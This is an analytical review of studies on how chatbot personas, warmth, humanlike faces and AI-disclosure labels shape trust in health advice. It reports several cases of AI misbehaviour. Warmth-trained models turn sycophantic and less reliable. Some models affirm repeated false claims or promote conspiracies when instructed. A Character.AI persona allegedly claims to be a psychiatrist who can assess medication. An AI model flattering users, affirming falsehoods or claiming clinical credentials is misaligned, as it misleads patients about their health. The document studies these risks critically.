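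The World Health Organization (WHO) has a chatbot called Florence, which combines a human name with a well-known institution. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention* (Lan, Zhu and Cheng, 2026) reports a survey in which people who rated Florence as more competent and felt more emotionally connected to it also saw the WHO as more committed to dialogue. Those who saw the WHO this way were more willing to be vaccinated. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may influence the WHO's reputation, but the survey didn't vary anything, so the influence could also run the other way. Someone who already trusts the WHO is likely to think well of its chatbot and to accept vaccines. In that case, trust would pass from the institution to the persona, and it would be well founded only if the institution checks what the chatbot tells people.

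### A human nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

Most of these experiments were too small to detect a modest effect of a persona's title. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a much larger one, with 1,502 US adults. Participants read conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. One group read that the adviser was "Nurse Dobson", a licensed nurse replying through an online patient portal. Another group read that it was an "AI nurse", custom-built with medical data to simulate a health professional. The third group read that it was ChatGPT, a general-purpose system not built for clinical use.

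The researchers also varied whether the adviser gave expected or surprising advice. Someone trying to lower their cholesterol heard either that they should cut saturated fat or that full-fat dairy was fine if they ate fewer carbohydrates. Someone with chest discomfort heard either that they should go to the emergency room or that they should treat acid reflux because other details made a heart attack unlikely. The researchers considered both kinds of advice accurate.

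| What varied | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Should the person follow it? (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse Dobson | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Expected advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Surprising advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

People found the human nurse's advice more credible than the advice of either AI system. They rated the "AI nurse" no more credible than ChatGPT, and its average was slightly lower. They also rated the two systems about equally competent (4.82 and 4.88 out of 7), below the human nurse (5.6). The advantage therefore seems to come from being a human nurse, since calling an AI a nurse did not give it the same advantage.

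This is the best evidence here that a clinical title does little to raise trust in a system that people know to be AI. However, ChatGPT is famous and many participants had used it, while the "AI nurse" was new to them. A title might increase trust in an unknown chatbot and still only bring it level with a familiar one. To test the title itself, the researchers would have needed an equally unfamiliar chatbot without it. The result also applies only to people who noticed the source, since the study excluded anyone who could not identify it.

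Landrum and colleagues conclude that the content of the advice mattered more than its source. This holds for judgments of whether the person should follow the advice, where the gap between expected and surprising advice (0.28) was nearly twice the gap between the nurse and the AI systems (0.14 to 0.16). But for credibility, the two gaps were about equal (0.34 for content and 0.32 to 0.40 for source).

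The content of the advice mattered most in the chest-pain case, where participants rated surprising advice 0.48 points less credible, compared with 0.20 in the cholesterol case. The researchers attribute this to the higher stakes. But the surprising advice about chest pain was also less cautious, so participants could have marked it down because waiting at home with a possible heart attack is dangerous, rather than because the advice was counterintuitive.

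Surprising advice lost about as much credibility when it came from the human nurse as when it came from the AI systems. A trusted title apparently doesn't persuade people to accept accurate advice that sounds wrong to them, which is when it would be most useful. None of the advice was clearly incorrect, so the experiment does not show whether a title would make people accept bad advice.

Another scenario was about freezing eggs to preserve fertility, with advice that was neutral, leaned conservative or leaned liberal. People did not see AI advice as less politically biased than the nurse's, although the researchers had expected them to. People again rated the nurse's advice the most credible.

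The "AI nurse" title may have made a difference to people who were sceptical about medicine. Landrum and colleagues measured this scepticism with statements such as "home remedies are often better than those prescribed by a doctor". More sceptical people tended to rate the "AI nurse" as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but not ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that such people want medical knowledge from a source outside the medical establishment. However, the analysis was exploratory, and a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ratings. The researchers also state in the abstract that sceptics saw the human nurse as less competent, but that correlation was weaker and not significant (−0.08, p = 0.10).

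If the pattern is real, giving a chatbot a clinical title might help it reach people who avoid doctors, but those people may also be the least likely to check its advice with a doctor.

A deployer can signal expertise without a professional title by explaining where the advice comes from. *Tweaking the Messages and Approaching the Glass Box* reports an experiment in which a chatbot encouraged 374 people to seek help for symptoms of depression. They trusted it more when it explained that human knowledge had played a large part in its algorithm rather than a small one. Such an explanation can be true, unlike the title "nurse", and a deployer could support it by naming the clinicians who reviewed the content. But it may not always work, since the description of the "AI nurse" also mentioned medical data and the persona had no advantage over ChatGPT.

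### AI doctors with human faces

When a chatbot has a doctor's photograph and name as well as the title, people may respond to it more as they would to a human doctor. Chen, Wang and Qiu (2026) examined this in *Who is more trustworthy*, which reports four scenario studies with 976 people recruited through a Chinese survey platform. Participants looked at screenshots of a consultation with a triage doctor, who decides what kind of care a patient needs.

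In the first study, the patient had persistent headaches. The human doctor had a photograph and a name, and the AI doctor had a robot avatar. Trust averaged 6.09 out of 7 for the human and 5.04 for the AI. In another study, people trusted the human more whether or not they were enthusiastic about AI, but the gap was smaller among those who were (6.19 against 5.72) than among those who were not (4.76 against 3.30).

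The researchers then gave an AI doctor the human doctor's photograph, name and first-person introduction, and labelled it as AI. A second AI doctor had a humanlike face but no name, and did not refer to itself as "I". Participants rated how close they felt to the doctor, including whether it understood and empathised with them. They felt about as close to the named AI (5.59 out of 7) as to the human (5.69), and much less close to the unnamed AI (3.99).

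This similarity disappeared when the problem was more serious and more private. In the next study, some people read about a patient with a sore throat and a blocked nose, and others about a patient whose symptoms suggested HIV.

| Felt closeness (1–7) | Cold symptoms | Possible HIV |
|---|---|---|
| Human doctor | 5.34 | 5.64 |
| AI doctor with photograph and name | 5.38 | 3.98 |
| AI doctor without a name | 3.36 | 2.91 |

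For a cold, the humanlike AI doctor scored as well as the human doctor. For possible HIV, it scored 1.66 points lower than the human doctor, but still higher than the AI doctor without a name. Chen, Wang and Qiu recommend humanlike AI for routine problems and human doctors, or AI with human oversight, for sensitive ones. But the two cases differed in severity as well as privacy, and a patient who may have HIV needs tests and treatment that a chatbot can't provide. People might have preferred a human just as strongly for a serious illness without stigma.

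The researchers also write that a humanlike AI doctor can earn trust comparable to a human's. However, they compared the three doctors on closeness, and though they also measured trust, they did not report it separately for the two AI doctors. Closeness and trust were related in their data, but someone can feel that a doctor understands them and still doubt the diagnosis.

The size of the effect also needs caution. Adding a name, a real doctor's photograph and the word "I" raised closeness by 1.6 points or more in most comparisons, whereas Liu, Xu and Yao found that a human name alone had no detectable effect on willingness to disclose. The difference may be partly due to how the first study screened participants. It excluded everyone who answered incorrectly when asked whether they had seen a low-anthropomorphism AI, a high-anthropomorphism AI or a human. This left only people who had noticed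 the intended difference, and the question could also have revealed what the study was about.

The researchers acknowledge that labelling a photograph of a real doctor as AI can itself be confusing. The confusion may be greater in a live conversation. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment by Cheng Chen, S. Shyam Sundar and others in which 135 US adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot instructed to play a human doctor. The chatbot discussed the stresses of daily life and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment.

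More than half of the participants found Dr. Alex humanlike, whereas people who read the scripted chat with "Dr. Johnny Doe" tended to think they were dealing with a machine. Current language models may play a doctor more convincingly, although people can find a chatbot humanlike without believing it is a person. Everyone in the Dr. Alex experiment met the same persona, so the experiment does not show how much the title "Dr." contributed.

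Dr. Alex also offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation. When CareBot agreed, participants found Dr. Alex's assessment more credible. When it disagreed, they felt less certain about the medical judgement and were more likely to think that Dr. Alex was lazy. Tutella reports that both effects occurred only among people who saw Dr. Alex as more humanlike. Those people were not randomly chosen, so they may have differed from the others in other ways, such as how closely they followed the conversation.

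Some participants found Dr. Alex lazy, which suggests that they were judging it by the standards they would apply to a human doctor. A deployer could exploit this by adding a second named persona that always agrees with the first. Users would then trust the advice more, even if both personas ran on the same model and were likely to make the same mistakes.

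## Does a humanlike persona make people accept wrong health advice?

A persona that raises trust helps patients who would otherwise have ignored good advice and harms those who would otherwise have ignored bad advice. Researchers can separate these effects only by giving people both kinds of advice. They can then calculate discrimination:

discrimination = share who follow correct advice − share who follow wrong advice

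The score is 100 points if everyone follows the correct advice and nobody follows the wrong advice, and zero if people follow both equally often. The figures below are invented.

| | Unnamed chatbot | "Anna" |
|---|---|---|
| Follow correct advice | 85% | 92% |
| Follow wrong advice | 30% | 45% |
| Discrimination | 55 points | 47 points |

Anna's users follow more correct advice and more wrong advice, so the persona would probably look successful on a questionnaire about trust. But it increases their use of wrong advice more than their use of correct advice, so their discrimination between the two falls by 8 points.

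This can happen without people getting worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The odds of following advice are the number of people who follow it divided by the number who don't. In the example, the odds roughly double for both kinds of advice, from 5.7 to 11.5 for correct advice and from 0.43 to 0.82 for wrong advice. Anna makes people more willing to follow any advice, but the share who follow correct advice rises less because most people were already following it.

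The same doubling of the odds can help users who are too suspicious. If only 40% of them would follow correct advice and 5% would follow wrong advice, it raises those rates to about 57% and 9.5%. The gap between the rates, which measures how well users discriminate between correct and wrong advice, then grows from 35 points to about 48.

Whether patients end up better off also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose 1,000 patients each receive one piece of advice and 10% of it is wrong. With the percentages in the table, Anna leads 63 more patients to follow correct advice and 15 more to follow wrong advice. The persona does more harm than good if following wrong advice is, on average, more than about four times as bad as not following correct advice. If only 2% of the advice is wrong, the threshold rises to about 23 times.

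Few experiments on personas allow this calculation. Landrum and colleagues, for example, used only accurate advice.

### False claims from a chatty assistant

By contrast, *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026), a preregistered experiment with 477 participants, used only false claims. The Russian newspaper Век reported in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026) that the participants were US adults aged 18 to 77 who believed they were testing Aida, a new health assistant based on ChatGPT. The researchers had actually prepared the dialogue in advance.

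One version of Aida greeted people, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. The other version did none of this. Each false claim stayed on the screen for about eight seconds. One was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

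People trusted Aida more when it was more conversational, and they found its false information more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker negative machine heuristic (the view of machines as rigid and unfeeling). The conversational style did not make Aida seem more accurate or objective, so the added trust doesn't seem to have come from a belief that it knew more.

That explanation is less certain than the main result. In a 2025 conference abstract about the same experiment, Liao and Sundar wrote that the conversational style worked by strengthening the social presence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people trust something because it feels like a person. Both explanations may be true, since an assistant that feels like a person will usually also seem less mechanical. But it is hard to tell which impression led participants to trust the assistant if their answers fit either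 explanation.

The experiment can't measure how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, because nobody received correct advice from Aida. The chatty style might have raised trust in good advice just as much, or more. The style also combined several cues, which may not be equally misleading. Small talk isn't evidence that a claim about ginger is true, but remembering what the user said earlier is at least a sign that the assistant can take personal circumstances into account, which matters for advice about medicines.

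Participants also rated only their trust and the credibility of the information. Someone may find the ginger claim slightly more believable when a friendly assistant makes it and still have no intention of refusing chemotherapy.

### Warmth with right and wrong answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested warmth with both correct and incorrect answers, although their questions were about general knowledge, not health. They analysed data from 199 people who each answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared beside an answer from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong. For example, one question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil, and the chatbot suggested either Colombia, which was correct, or Venezuela.

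For the half of the design that concerned style, the researchers randomly assigned each person to a neutral or a warm chatbot. To keep the facts the same, they had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers with emojis and emotional words. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could ask the chatbot questions, search the web or use any other source, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy.

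When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance, which they define as accepting incorrect answers. However, warmth had almost the same effect when the chatbot was right, although that result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

| Effect of the warm style | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
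|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| Agreeing with a right answer | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.8 |
| Answering correctly, all questions | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.6 |

(These are conversions of the published coefficients and standard errors. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds doubled.)

The first two rows are too similar to give good reason to think that warmth specifically made people worse at spotting errors. They fit the invented example above, in which the persona roughly doubles the odds of following any advice. If that is what happened, the effect on discrimination between right and wrong advice depends on how often people would have agreed with a neutral chatbot.

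The result in the last row supports warmth, or at least doesn't count against it. People with the warm chatbot gave no fewer correct answers, even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, a much higher share than a decent health service would have. This is partly because rejecting a wrong suggestion doesn't always lead to the right answer. Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's suggestion of Venezuela could still choose another wrong country. In health care, too, a patient who ignores a chatbot's bad advice may do something equally unwise.

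There are two reasons to be careful with the estimates. The statistical models controlled for each person's general trust in chatbots, but participants reported that trust after using the warm or neutral chatbot. If the warm style raised their general trust, the models would have removed part of the style's effect. The contrast in style was also modest, because participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.78, against 5.66 for the warm one). A character with a name, a face and a life story could have a larger effect.

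The research that Yazan and colleagues review is also mixed. Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse. But Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that sounding competent made people more accepting of chatbots, but warmth did not.

### Errors that sound reasonable

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, about correct and incorrect health advice. Each participant read 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn or a child with a high fever. An AI tool wrote the chatbot's replies. Denecke and Gabarron judged ten accurate and five inaccurate, without asking a clinician to check.

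Most participants did not accept whatever a chatbot told them. They judged the accurate advice to be accurate in 75% of cases and wrongly judged the inaccurate advice to be accurate in 23%, a difference of about 53 points. They were also much less willing to follow the inaccurate advice.

Some of the replies were meant to sound confident and others tentative. Denecke and Gabarron conclude that tone made little difference. But participants rated the "confident" replies 4.87 on average for sounding confident and the "tentative" ones 4.98, so they didn't perceive the intended difference. The study therefore can't show whether a noticeable change of tone would matter. It was also meant to vary confidence, not warmth, and none of the replies came from a named persona.

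The five pieces of wrong advice are more informative.

| Wrong advice about | Intended tone | Thought it was accurate | Willingness to follow (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with visual disturbance | Tentative | 36% | 3.71 |
| Chest pain | Tentative | 27% | 3.75 |
| Rash | Confident | 22% | 2.87 |
| Child with high fever | Confident | 17% | 2.54 |
| Heartburn | Confident | 11% | 2.44 |

People were more likely to believe both tentative errors than any of the confident ones, probably because of what the replies said. The tentative headache reply suggested that the cause was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", which is often true, and recommended rest and water. The confident heartburn reply told the user to ignore the problem because heartburn is never dangerous, which is easy to doubt. Since each problem had its own wrong reply, the study can't separate the effect of the wording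 from that of the medical content.

In Denecke and Gabarron's study, wrong advice about chest pain was the second most believed and wrong advice about heartburn the least. These figures don't support their suggestion that people spot false reassurance more easily for conditions widely known to be dangerous, such as chest pain, than for a rash or heartburn.

The experiment with Aida was a demanding test of whether a conversational style can make people trust an absurd claim, in this case that ginger can beat chemotherapy. But the errors patients get from current language models are more likely to resemble the headache reply. A warm persona suits that kind of error well, because a kind person might also say "it's probably nothing, get some rest." No experiment has yet varied both warmth and the plausibility of the error.

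Disclaimers did not consistently lead people to say they would seek a second opinion. The share who said they would ranged from 50% for accurate advice about a rash to 89% for bad advice about heartburn, and both replies included a disclaimer. People were probably responding to the advice rather than the disclaimer. The wording of the disclaimers also varied, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, so later answers may reflect what people had learned from earlier exchanges.

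### Getting people to check

If a persona makes people readier to accept everything, encouraging them to check the answers could restore some of their ability to tell right from wrong ones. Liao and Sundar tested this in the experiment with Aida. One group could not verify the information, a second saw only a cue, a third had to click a button to check before continuing, and a fourth could choose whether to check.

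Checking the false information made people find it less credible, but a cue that it might need checking had almost no effect on its own. McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, while Век describes it as a nonworking button that invited people to check. In either case, the cue gave people no way to check the information.

According to Век, 61 of the 122 people who could choose whether to check did so. They may have been more sceptical from the start, so comparing them with the other 61 could exaggerate the effect of checking. The group that had to check avoids this problem because the researchers assigned people to it at random.

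Checking seems to have affected a different belief than the conversational style did. The style made Aida seem less mechanical, while Liao and Sundar report in the conference abstract that checking weakened the belief that machines are accurate and objective. A user who has checked one claim may therefore still find Aida pleasant to talk to but no longer assume that it is accurate.

Lower trust is only an improvement if users still trust correct advice. Every claim in this experiment was false, so people who checked had good reason to lose trust. A checking tool that confirms good answers and exposes bad ones should help users tell correct advice from incorrect advice. A tool that makes them suspicious of everything could leave that ability unchanged or weaken it, and patients might then ignore sound advice to see a doctor.

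Other evidence suggests that reminders are weak. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, found that cues to verify did not make people more likely to check the answers of AI search engines, and that highly credible sources made them less likely to check. Checking less is reasonable when the sources support the answer, but a persona that mentions "doctors at our hospital" could discourage checking even when the sources don't support what it says.

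When people aren't prompted to check a chatbot's answers, whether they do so seems to depend mostly on the person. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages participants opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, whether or not the answer was correct.

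Those checks were not very effective. Visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict more correct answers. Consulting another AI source did, but when Yazan and colleagues analysed right and wrong chatbot answers separately, the benefit was significant only when the chatbot had been right. The second source may mainly have confirmed answers that were already correct. Search results often mislead on the questions used in the study, so web searches may help more with common health questions.

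Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people answered medical questions with or without an AI system and could also use other sources. Searching the web reduced blind agreement with the AI, but people with AI access were still less accurate overall than those without it.

In everyday use, people may check chatbots' health advice less often than participants did in these experiments. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Twelve of the 63 had cross-checked what they were told and 30 had followed it. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. The low rate of following the advice may mean that many of them asked out of curiosity and saw little to check. The survey is from early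 2025, and habits may have changed as chatbots became more common.

A persona might itself encourage people to check what it tells them. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) compared a friendly persona with a scientific one in a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health. The friendly version used emojis, humour and personal remarks, and said that filtered coffee is tastier and less likely to "mess up your cholesterol levels". The scientific version called the same coffee "less atherogenic" (less likely to clog the arteries) and cited medical authorities.

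Both versions gave the same facts over three replies, one of which contained an error. Each reply linked to a simulated journal article and a simulated popular article, both accurate, and both personas told people to read more there. The 57 participants then answered a true-or-false question about each reply. Degachi and colleagues expected the scientific persona to sound more certain, so that people would check its claims less and accept more of its errors.

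The researchers report that persona design is a promising way to influence how often people use source pages. The persona's effect on checking and on how risky the system seemed depended on people's health literacy. A style that leads one patient to open the sources may not work for another, which is a problem for a service that shows everyone the same Anna persona.

The researchers counted each time a source page loaded, which doesn't show how many people checked the sources, because one person going back and forth between the chat and an article could add several to the total. They also counted unique links, which is a better guide to how much of the evidence people looked at.

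Unlike the experiment with Aida, this one can measure how well people told correct replies from incorrect ones, because everyone saw two correct replies and one incorrect reply. But with about 28 people per persona and one error per person, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 37 percentage points or more in the share of people who accepted the error. A deployer would need a far larger trial to detect smaller differences.

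Degachi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged AI answers more accurately when they clicked on the links. This supports making sources easy to open, but a persona that increases clicks might not have the same benefit, because people who click of their own accord may be more careful readers.

### When warmth changes the advice itself

Making a language model warmer can change the answer itself, apart from any effect on how people respond to it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to be warm became less reliable and more sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user).

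Reliability fell even though the researchers asked for all factual details to be preserved. Their instructions were to rewrite a model's responses in a warmer style, with more empathy, reassurance and informal language, without making them much longer.

Warmth could reduce accuracy in health care. The rewriting instructions call for "sincere reassurance" and for validating the user's feelings. If a patient writes that their chest pain must be stress and that they are frightened of hospitals, the most comforting reply is to agree. A model that has learned to comfort people may be less likely to tell them to call an ambulance.

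None of the experiments on warm or chatty styles could detect this effect, because both versions of their prepared answers contained the same facts.

In a real service, the two effects would multiply. In the invented example, 10% of the advice to 1,000 patients was wrong, and Anna increased the number who followed wrong advice from 30 to 45. If the instruction to be warm also raised the share of wrong advice to 12%, 54 patients would follow wrong advice. About 810 would follow correct advice, fewer than the 828 with Anna at a 10% error rate but more than the 765 without a persona.

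Writing "be warm and friendly" in a model's instructions changes the model less than retraining does, so accuracy may fall less or not at all. The 2025 result also comes from models that are now more than a year old. A deployer can only know the effect on the current model by asking it the same medical questions with and without the persona's instructions and comparing the answers. Some of the questions should include a mistaken belief or signs of distress, because neutral questions alone could miss the situations in which warmth causes problems.

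Recent models differ greatly in how easily users can push them into errors. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test of seven models in which a user kept repeating the same false statement. The models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. The test did not vary warmth, but because some models almost never affirmed the statement, the choice of model may matter more for accuracy than whether it has a human name.

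A deployer can also instruct the model to be accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model told to argue either for or against it. The models could strengthen belief as well as weaken it. People whose chatbot argued for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those whose chatbot argued against it.

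When Costello and colleagues told the model to give only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies. Later corrections also reversed the false beliefs. They did not study health advice or personas, and a model instructed to mislead differs from one that is merely too reassuring. But their result makes it plausible that an instruction to be accurate could offset some of the damage from an instruction to be warm. The two instructions are equally easy to add to Anna's script.

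## Does telling users that the persona is an AI correct their trust?

A deployer can also add a notice without changing Anna's manner. "Anna is an AI" could address users who may think a person is typing. "Anna is not a nurse or doctor" could address those who know that Anna is software but may assume that a clinician oversees it. Other users may understand that no person is typing and no clinician is overseeing Anna, but still overestimate how often the answers are right. For them, the notice could say "This answer may be wrong".

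A permanent notice that the persona is an AI appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it can't show users which answers to doubt. If it lowers trust in every answer, it has the opposite effect to Anna's persona in the earlier invented example. The gap between how often users follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice would then widen among users who trust too much and narrow among suspicious ones.

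A notice that the persona is an AI could reduce trust more selectively if it removed a mistaken reason for trust. Someone who believes Anna only because they think a nurse is typing should trust the advice less after learning that Anna is an AI, but someone who has checked the advice against a hospital leaflet has no reason to change their mind.

### How many people think a chatbot is human?

Telling users that a persona is an AI can only inform those who don't already know. *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human* (Fukuoka, 2026) analysed a trial in which 92 women in the United States exchanged text messages about heart attacks with a scripted chatbot. The chatbot introduced itself as HeartBot but never said that it was an AI. Afterwards, 31 of the women (34%) said they had texted a human.

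About a third of the women thought HeartBot was human, despite the "bot" in its name. Recent experience with chatbots made little difference. Of the women who had used one in the previous month, 32% thought HeartBot was human, compared with 36% of the rest.

The true share of mistaken users may be lower. The researchers asked the question four to six weeks after the conversation and offered only two answers, so some women may have guessed. Research staff had also contacted participants and given them the number to text, which made it more plausible that a human was replying.

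Women who found the messages more humanlike were more likely to think a person had written them; the odds were 2.4 times as high for each extra point on a seven-point scale. But the women answered both questions in the same survey, so believing they had texted a person may have led some to rate the messages as more humanlike. Women who believed this did not rate the messages as significantly more effective than the other women did (5.9 against 5.6 out of 7), so there is no clear sign that the mistake raised their opinion of the content.

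### What happens when people learn that advice comes from an AI

In *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026) asked 650 US adults to imagine having dental implant surgery. Each person saw one of five videos with identical aftercare instructions. The presenter was a real woman, a nearly photorealistic AI avatar or an animated AI avatar. Some of those who saw an avatar learned beforehand that AI had generated the video.

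| Presenter | Would follow the instructions (1–7) | Would return to the dentist (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Real woman | 6.52 | 6.48 |
| Realistic avatar, no label | 6.53 | 6.32 |
| Realistic avatar, labelled as AI | 6.36 | 6.17 |
| Animated avatar, no label | 6.27 | 5.97 |
| Animated avatar, labelled as AI | 6.42 | 6.16 |

(The averages for the labelled avatars follow from the published regression coefficients.)

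Benadof and colleagues conclude that labelling the avatars as AI did not affect people's intention to follow the instructions but made them less likely to return to the dentist. The second conclusion rests on comparing the labelled avatars with the real woman, so the presenter differed as well as the label. Comparing the same avatar with and without the label isolates the label's effect. For the realistic avatar, the label lowered willingness to return by about 0.16 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 0.41 lower to 0.10 higher. For the animated avatar, it raised willingness by about 0.19 points, perhaps because a stylised presenter looks less odd once people know why it looks that way. Neither difference was statistically significant.

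The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that an AI label drives patients away, though it could have missed a modest effect.

A second experiment, with 256 people, compared a male and a female version of the realistic avatar. The avatar's gender made no difference overall. Women were more willing to follow instructions from the male avatar (6.69 against 6.37, p = 0.05), while men leaned slightly the other way. The result for women only just reached the usual threshold for significance, and because there was only one avatar of each gender, some other difference between the two could explain it. The researchers did not vary the AI label, so it is unclear whether disclosure would weaken such a preference. Huo and colleagues labelled both of their sleep-advice videos as AI-generated, and the more humanlike presenter still gave viewers a stronger sense that someone was there, so disclosure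 doesn't cancel every humanlike cue.

Knowing that a source was an AI lowered trust more clearly when the alternative was an expert. In February 2024, researchers in Germany showed 1,059 adults accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The information came from either a chatbot called ChatAI or a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". People rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11 out of 7) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96). The researchers had expected people to trust the chatbot more because machines seem objective, but people saw the scientist as more objective too.

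The human scientist had a name and two academic titles, so the gap of about half a standard deviation in trustworthiness can't be attributed to the AI label alone. The researchers also varied whether the text appeared all at once or message by message, with typing indicators. People found both ChatAI and the professor more trustworthy, and their information more credible, when the text appeared message by message.

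Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, came closer to isolating the effect of the AI label. They recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom who had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and asked each to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants then had a three-round debate with a language model instructed to change their minds. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others were told their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A control group discussed the fire service with the model. The final sample was 554 people.

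Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 percentage points with the AI label and about 13 with the human label, a difference of 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2). Confidence rose slightly in the control group. The share of people who ended below the midpoint of the scale was 12% with the AI label and 18% with the human label, but that difference was not significant.

Participants rated the AI as less neutral and as a greater threat to both their freedom and their self-image. The same words apparently seemed more partisan when people knew a machine had written them. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, reasoning that people would feel less threatened by a machine and would see it as more neutral.

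The researchers excluded 87 people in the human-label group who doubted that they were talking to a human, but made no matching exclusion in the AI-label group. This is a weakness because doubters may be harder to persuade in general. But they would need to have been very different from the other participants to explain the result. Given the group sizes implied by the published statistics (about 182 people for the human label and 185 for the AI label), the two labels would come out equal only if the 87 doubters had become about 5 points more confident in their conspiracy theory on average. Every other group that debated the model became less confident.

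The result may not hold elsewhere. Ballot and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues, which used much the same method on conspiracy theories of all kinds and found no meaningful difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, or have become warier over time. In both of their own debate conditions, a second model rewrote the replies to sound human, which made them less polite and may have seemed stranger coming from a declared AI. *Beyond the Assigned Label*, a study of single sessions with a mental health chatbot, found that disclosing the AI had no significant effect on perceived empathy, satisfaction or the session's impact. People who were more accepting of AI beforehand rated its empathy and impact higher. The study did not check whether the label had changed what participants believed.

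The effect of an AI label seems to range from almost nothing to cutting a chatbot's influence by nearly half. None of these experiments compared good advice with bad. The sunscreen information was correct, the dental instructions were sound, and the debating model argued against conspiracy theories. Where the AI source had less influence, people were probably less receptive to something worth hearing. The same label might also protect people by reducing the influence of a chatbot that was wrong by just as much.

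### Warning that an answer may be wrong

The German researchers had tested a disclaimer in an earlier experiment in October 2023. All 508 participants read a conversation in which ChatAI correctly explained nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality.

The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot (p = 0.11) or how credible they found the information (p = 0.15). It lowered perceived objectivity by about 0.2 standard deviations, less than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. A small drop in trust is still possible, perhaps up to 0.3 standard deviations. People's ratings were far more closely related to their existing attitudes to chatbots than to the disclaimer.

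Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's data sources. But the results were similar among those who answered correctly, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. The warning was also generic and gave no reason to doubt any particular statement about sunscreen, so readers who found the text sensible could reasonably have kept trusting it.

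This fits the experiment with Aida, in which a cue to verify had almost no effect but making people check a false claim reduced its credibility. A more specific warning might work better than the generic one. "I don't know which other medicines you take, and that could change this answer" identifies a particular weakness and suggests what to ask a pharmacist. It would appear only beside answers with that weakness, so it could lower trust in those answers without lowering trust in the others.

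### A persona that claims a licence

None of these experiments tested a notice such as "Anna is not a nurse or doctor". In the closest evidence, Landrum and colleagues found that people considered an "AI nurse" no more credible than ChatGPT. If people who know that the adviser is software pay little attention to its title, a notice disclaiming the title may have little effect on their trust. Such a notice could matter much more if the chatbot insists in conversation that it is qualified.

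In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity*, filed on 1 May 2026, the Pennsylvania Department of State alleges that a character called "Emilie" presented itself as a doctor. Emilie was on Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for others to talk to, and was described there as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." According to the petition, an investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired, and Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, Emilie allegedly replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

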